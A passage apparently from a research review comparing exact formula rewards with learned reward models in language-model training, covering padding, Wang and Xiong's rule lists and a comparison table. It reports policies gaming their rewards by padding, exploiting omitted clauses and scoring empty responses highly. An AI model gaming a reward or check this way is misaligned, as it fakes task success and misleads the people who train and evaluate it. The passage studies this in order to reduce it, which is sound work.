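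The language-model judge did no measurable harm, so using a learned judge to assess the right property worked better than checking the wrong property exactly. However, the judge only identified which features an explanation cited, and the exact formula calculated the reward from those features. This setup resembles a reward machine with a learned labelling function, not a reward model that grades the whole response. The result also comes from a single run with one judge.

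The researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with other software, models and settings. The true score was lower than with the exact reward every time, and by more than two standard errors in seven cases. The loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller.

This design can't show whether a model would game the exact score, because the exact score also defines success. A later test on real access policies, which none of the trained models had seen, suggests that a model might. The model that had learned to pad scored 0.779, while the two trained on the exact score got 0.740 and 0.745. The differences were within the margin of error, but the padding model did not score lower, even though the score was meant to penalise padding.

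### Adding written rules to a reward model

Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward. Wang and Xiong had DeepSeek-R1 explain why one response was better than the other in each of 256 pairs, and turn its explanations into a short list of rules. During training, a smaller language model judged whether each response followed each rule. They scaled the share of rules followed and added it to the reward model's score.

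On a benchmark that corrects for length, the resulting model beat GPT-4's answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the best model trained without the rules. Wang and Xiong also report less reward hacking than with the reward model alone. Some of the improvement may come from brevity, because they told the judge to accept a response only if it was also concise.

A rule written in words is not an exact check when a language model applies it. Wang and Xiong had the judge repeat its verdicts 100 times with some randomness in its output, and it gave its more common answer only about 83% of the time on average.

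### The two kinds of reward side by side

In this table, "measured" means an experiment has shown the effect in at least one setting. "Argued" means the claim is based on reasoning about how the method works.

| Question | Formula or other exact check | Learned reward model or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the error lie? | **Measured.** The check omits part of the task, as in the train puzzles. | **Measured.** The model overrates some responses, including empty ones. |
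| Does it grow with optimisation? | **Measured.** The omission stays the same, but the policy exploits it more often as training continues. | **Measured.** The score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. |
| How do people notice it? | **Measured.** A stricter check exposes the shortcut, once somebody has thought of it. | **Measured.** Results on an outside benchmark fall while the reward rises. |
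| What does a repair cost? | **Argued.** An expert has to find the omission and write a new clause, but needs no new human judgements. | **Measured.** Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons and retrained the model, and the policy found new exploits. |
| Which tasks can it cover? | **Argued.** Tasks in which a program can recognise success from events, answers or tests. | **Argued.** Any task in which people can compare results, including counselling and fiction. |
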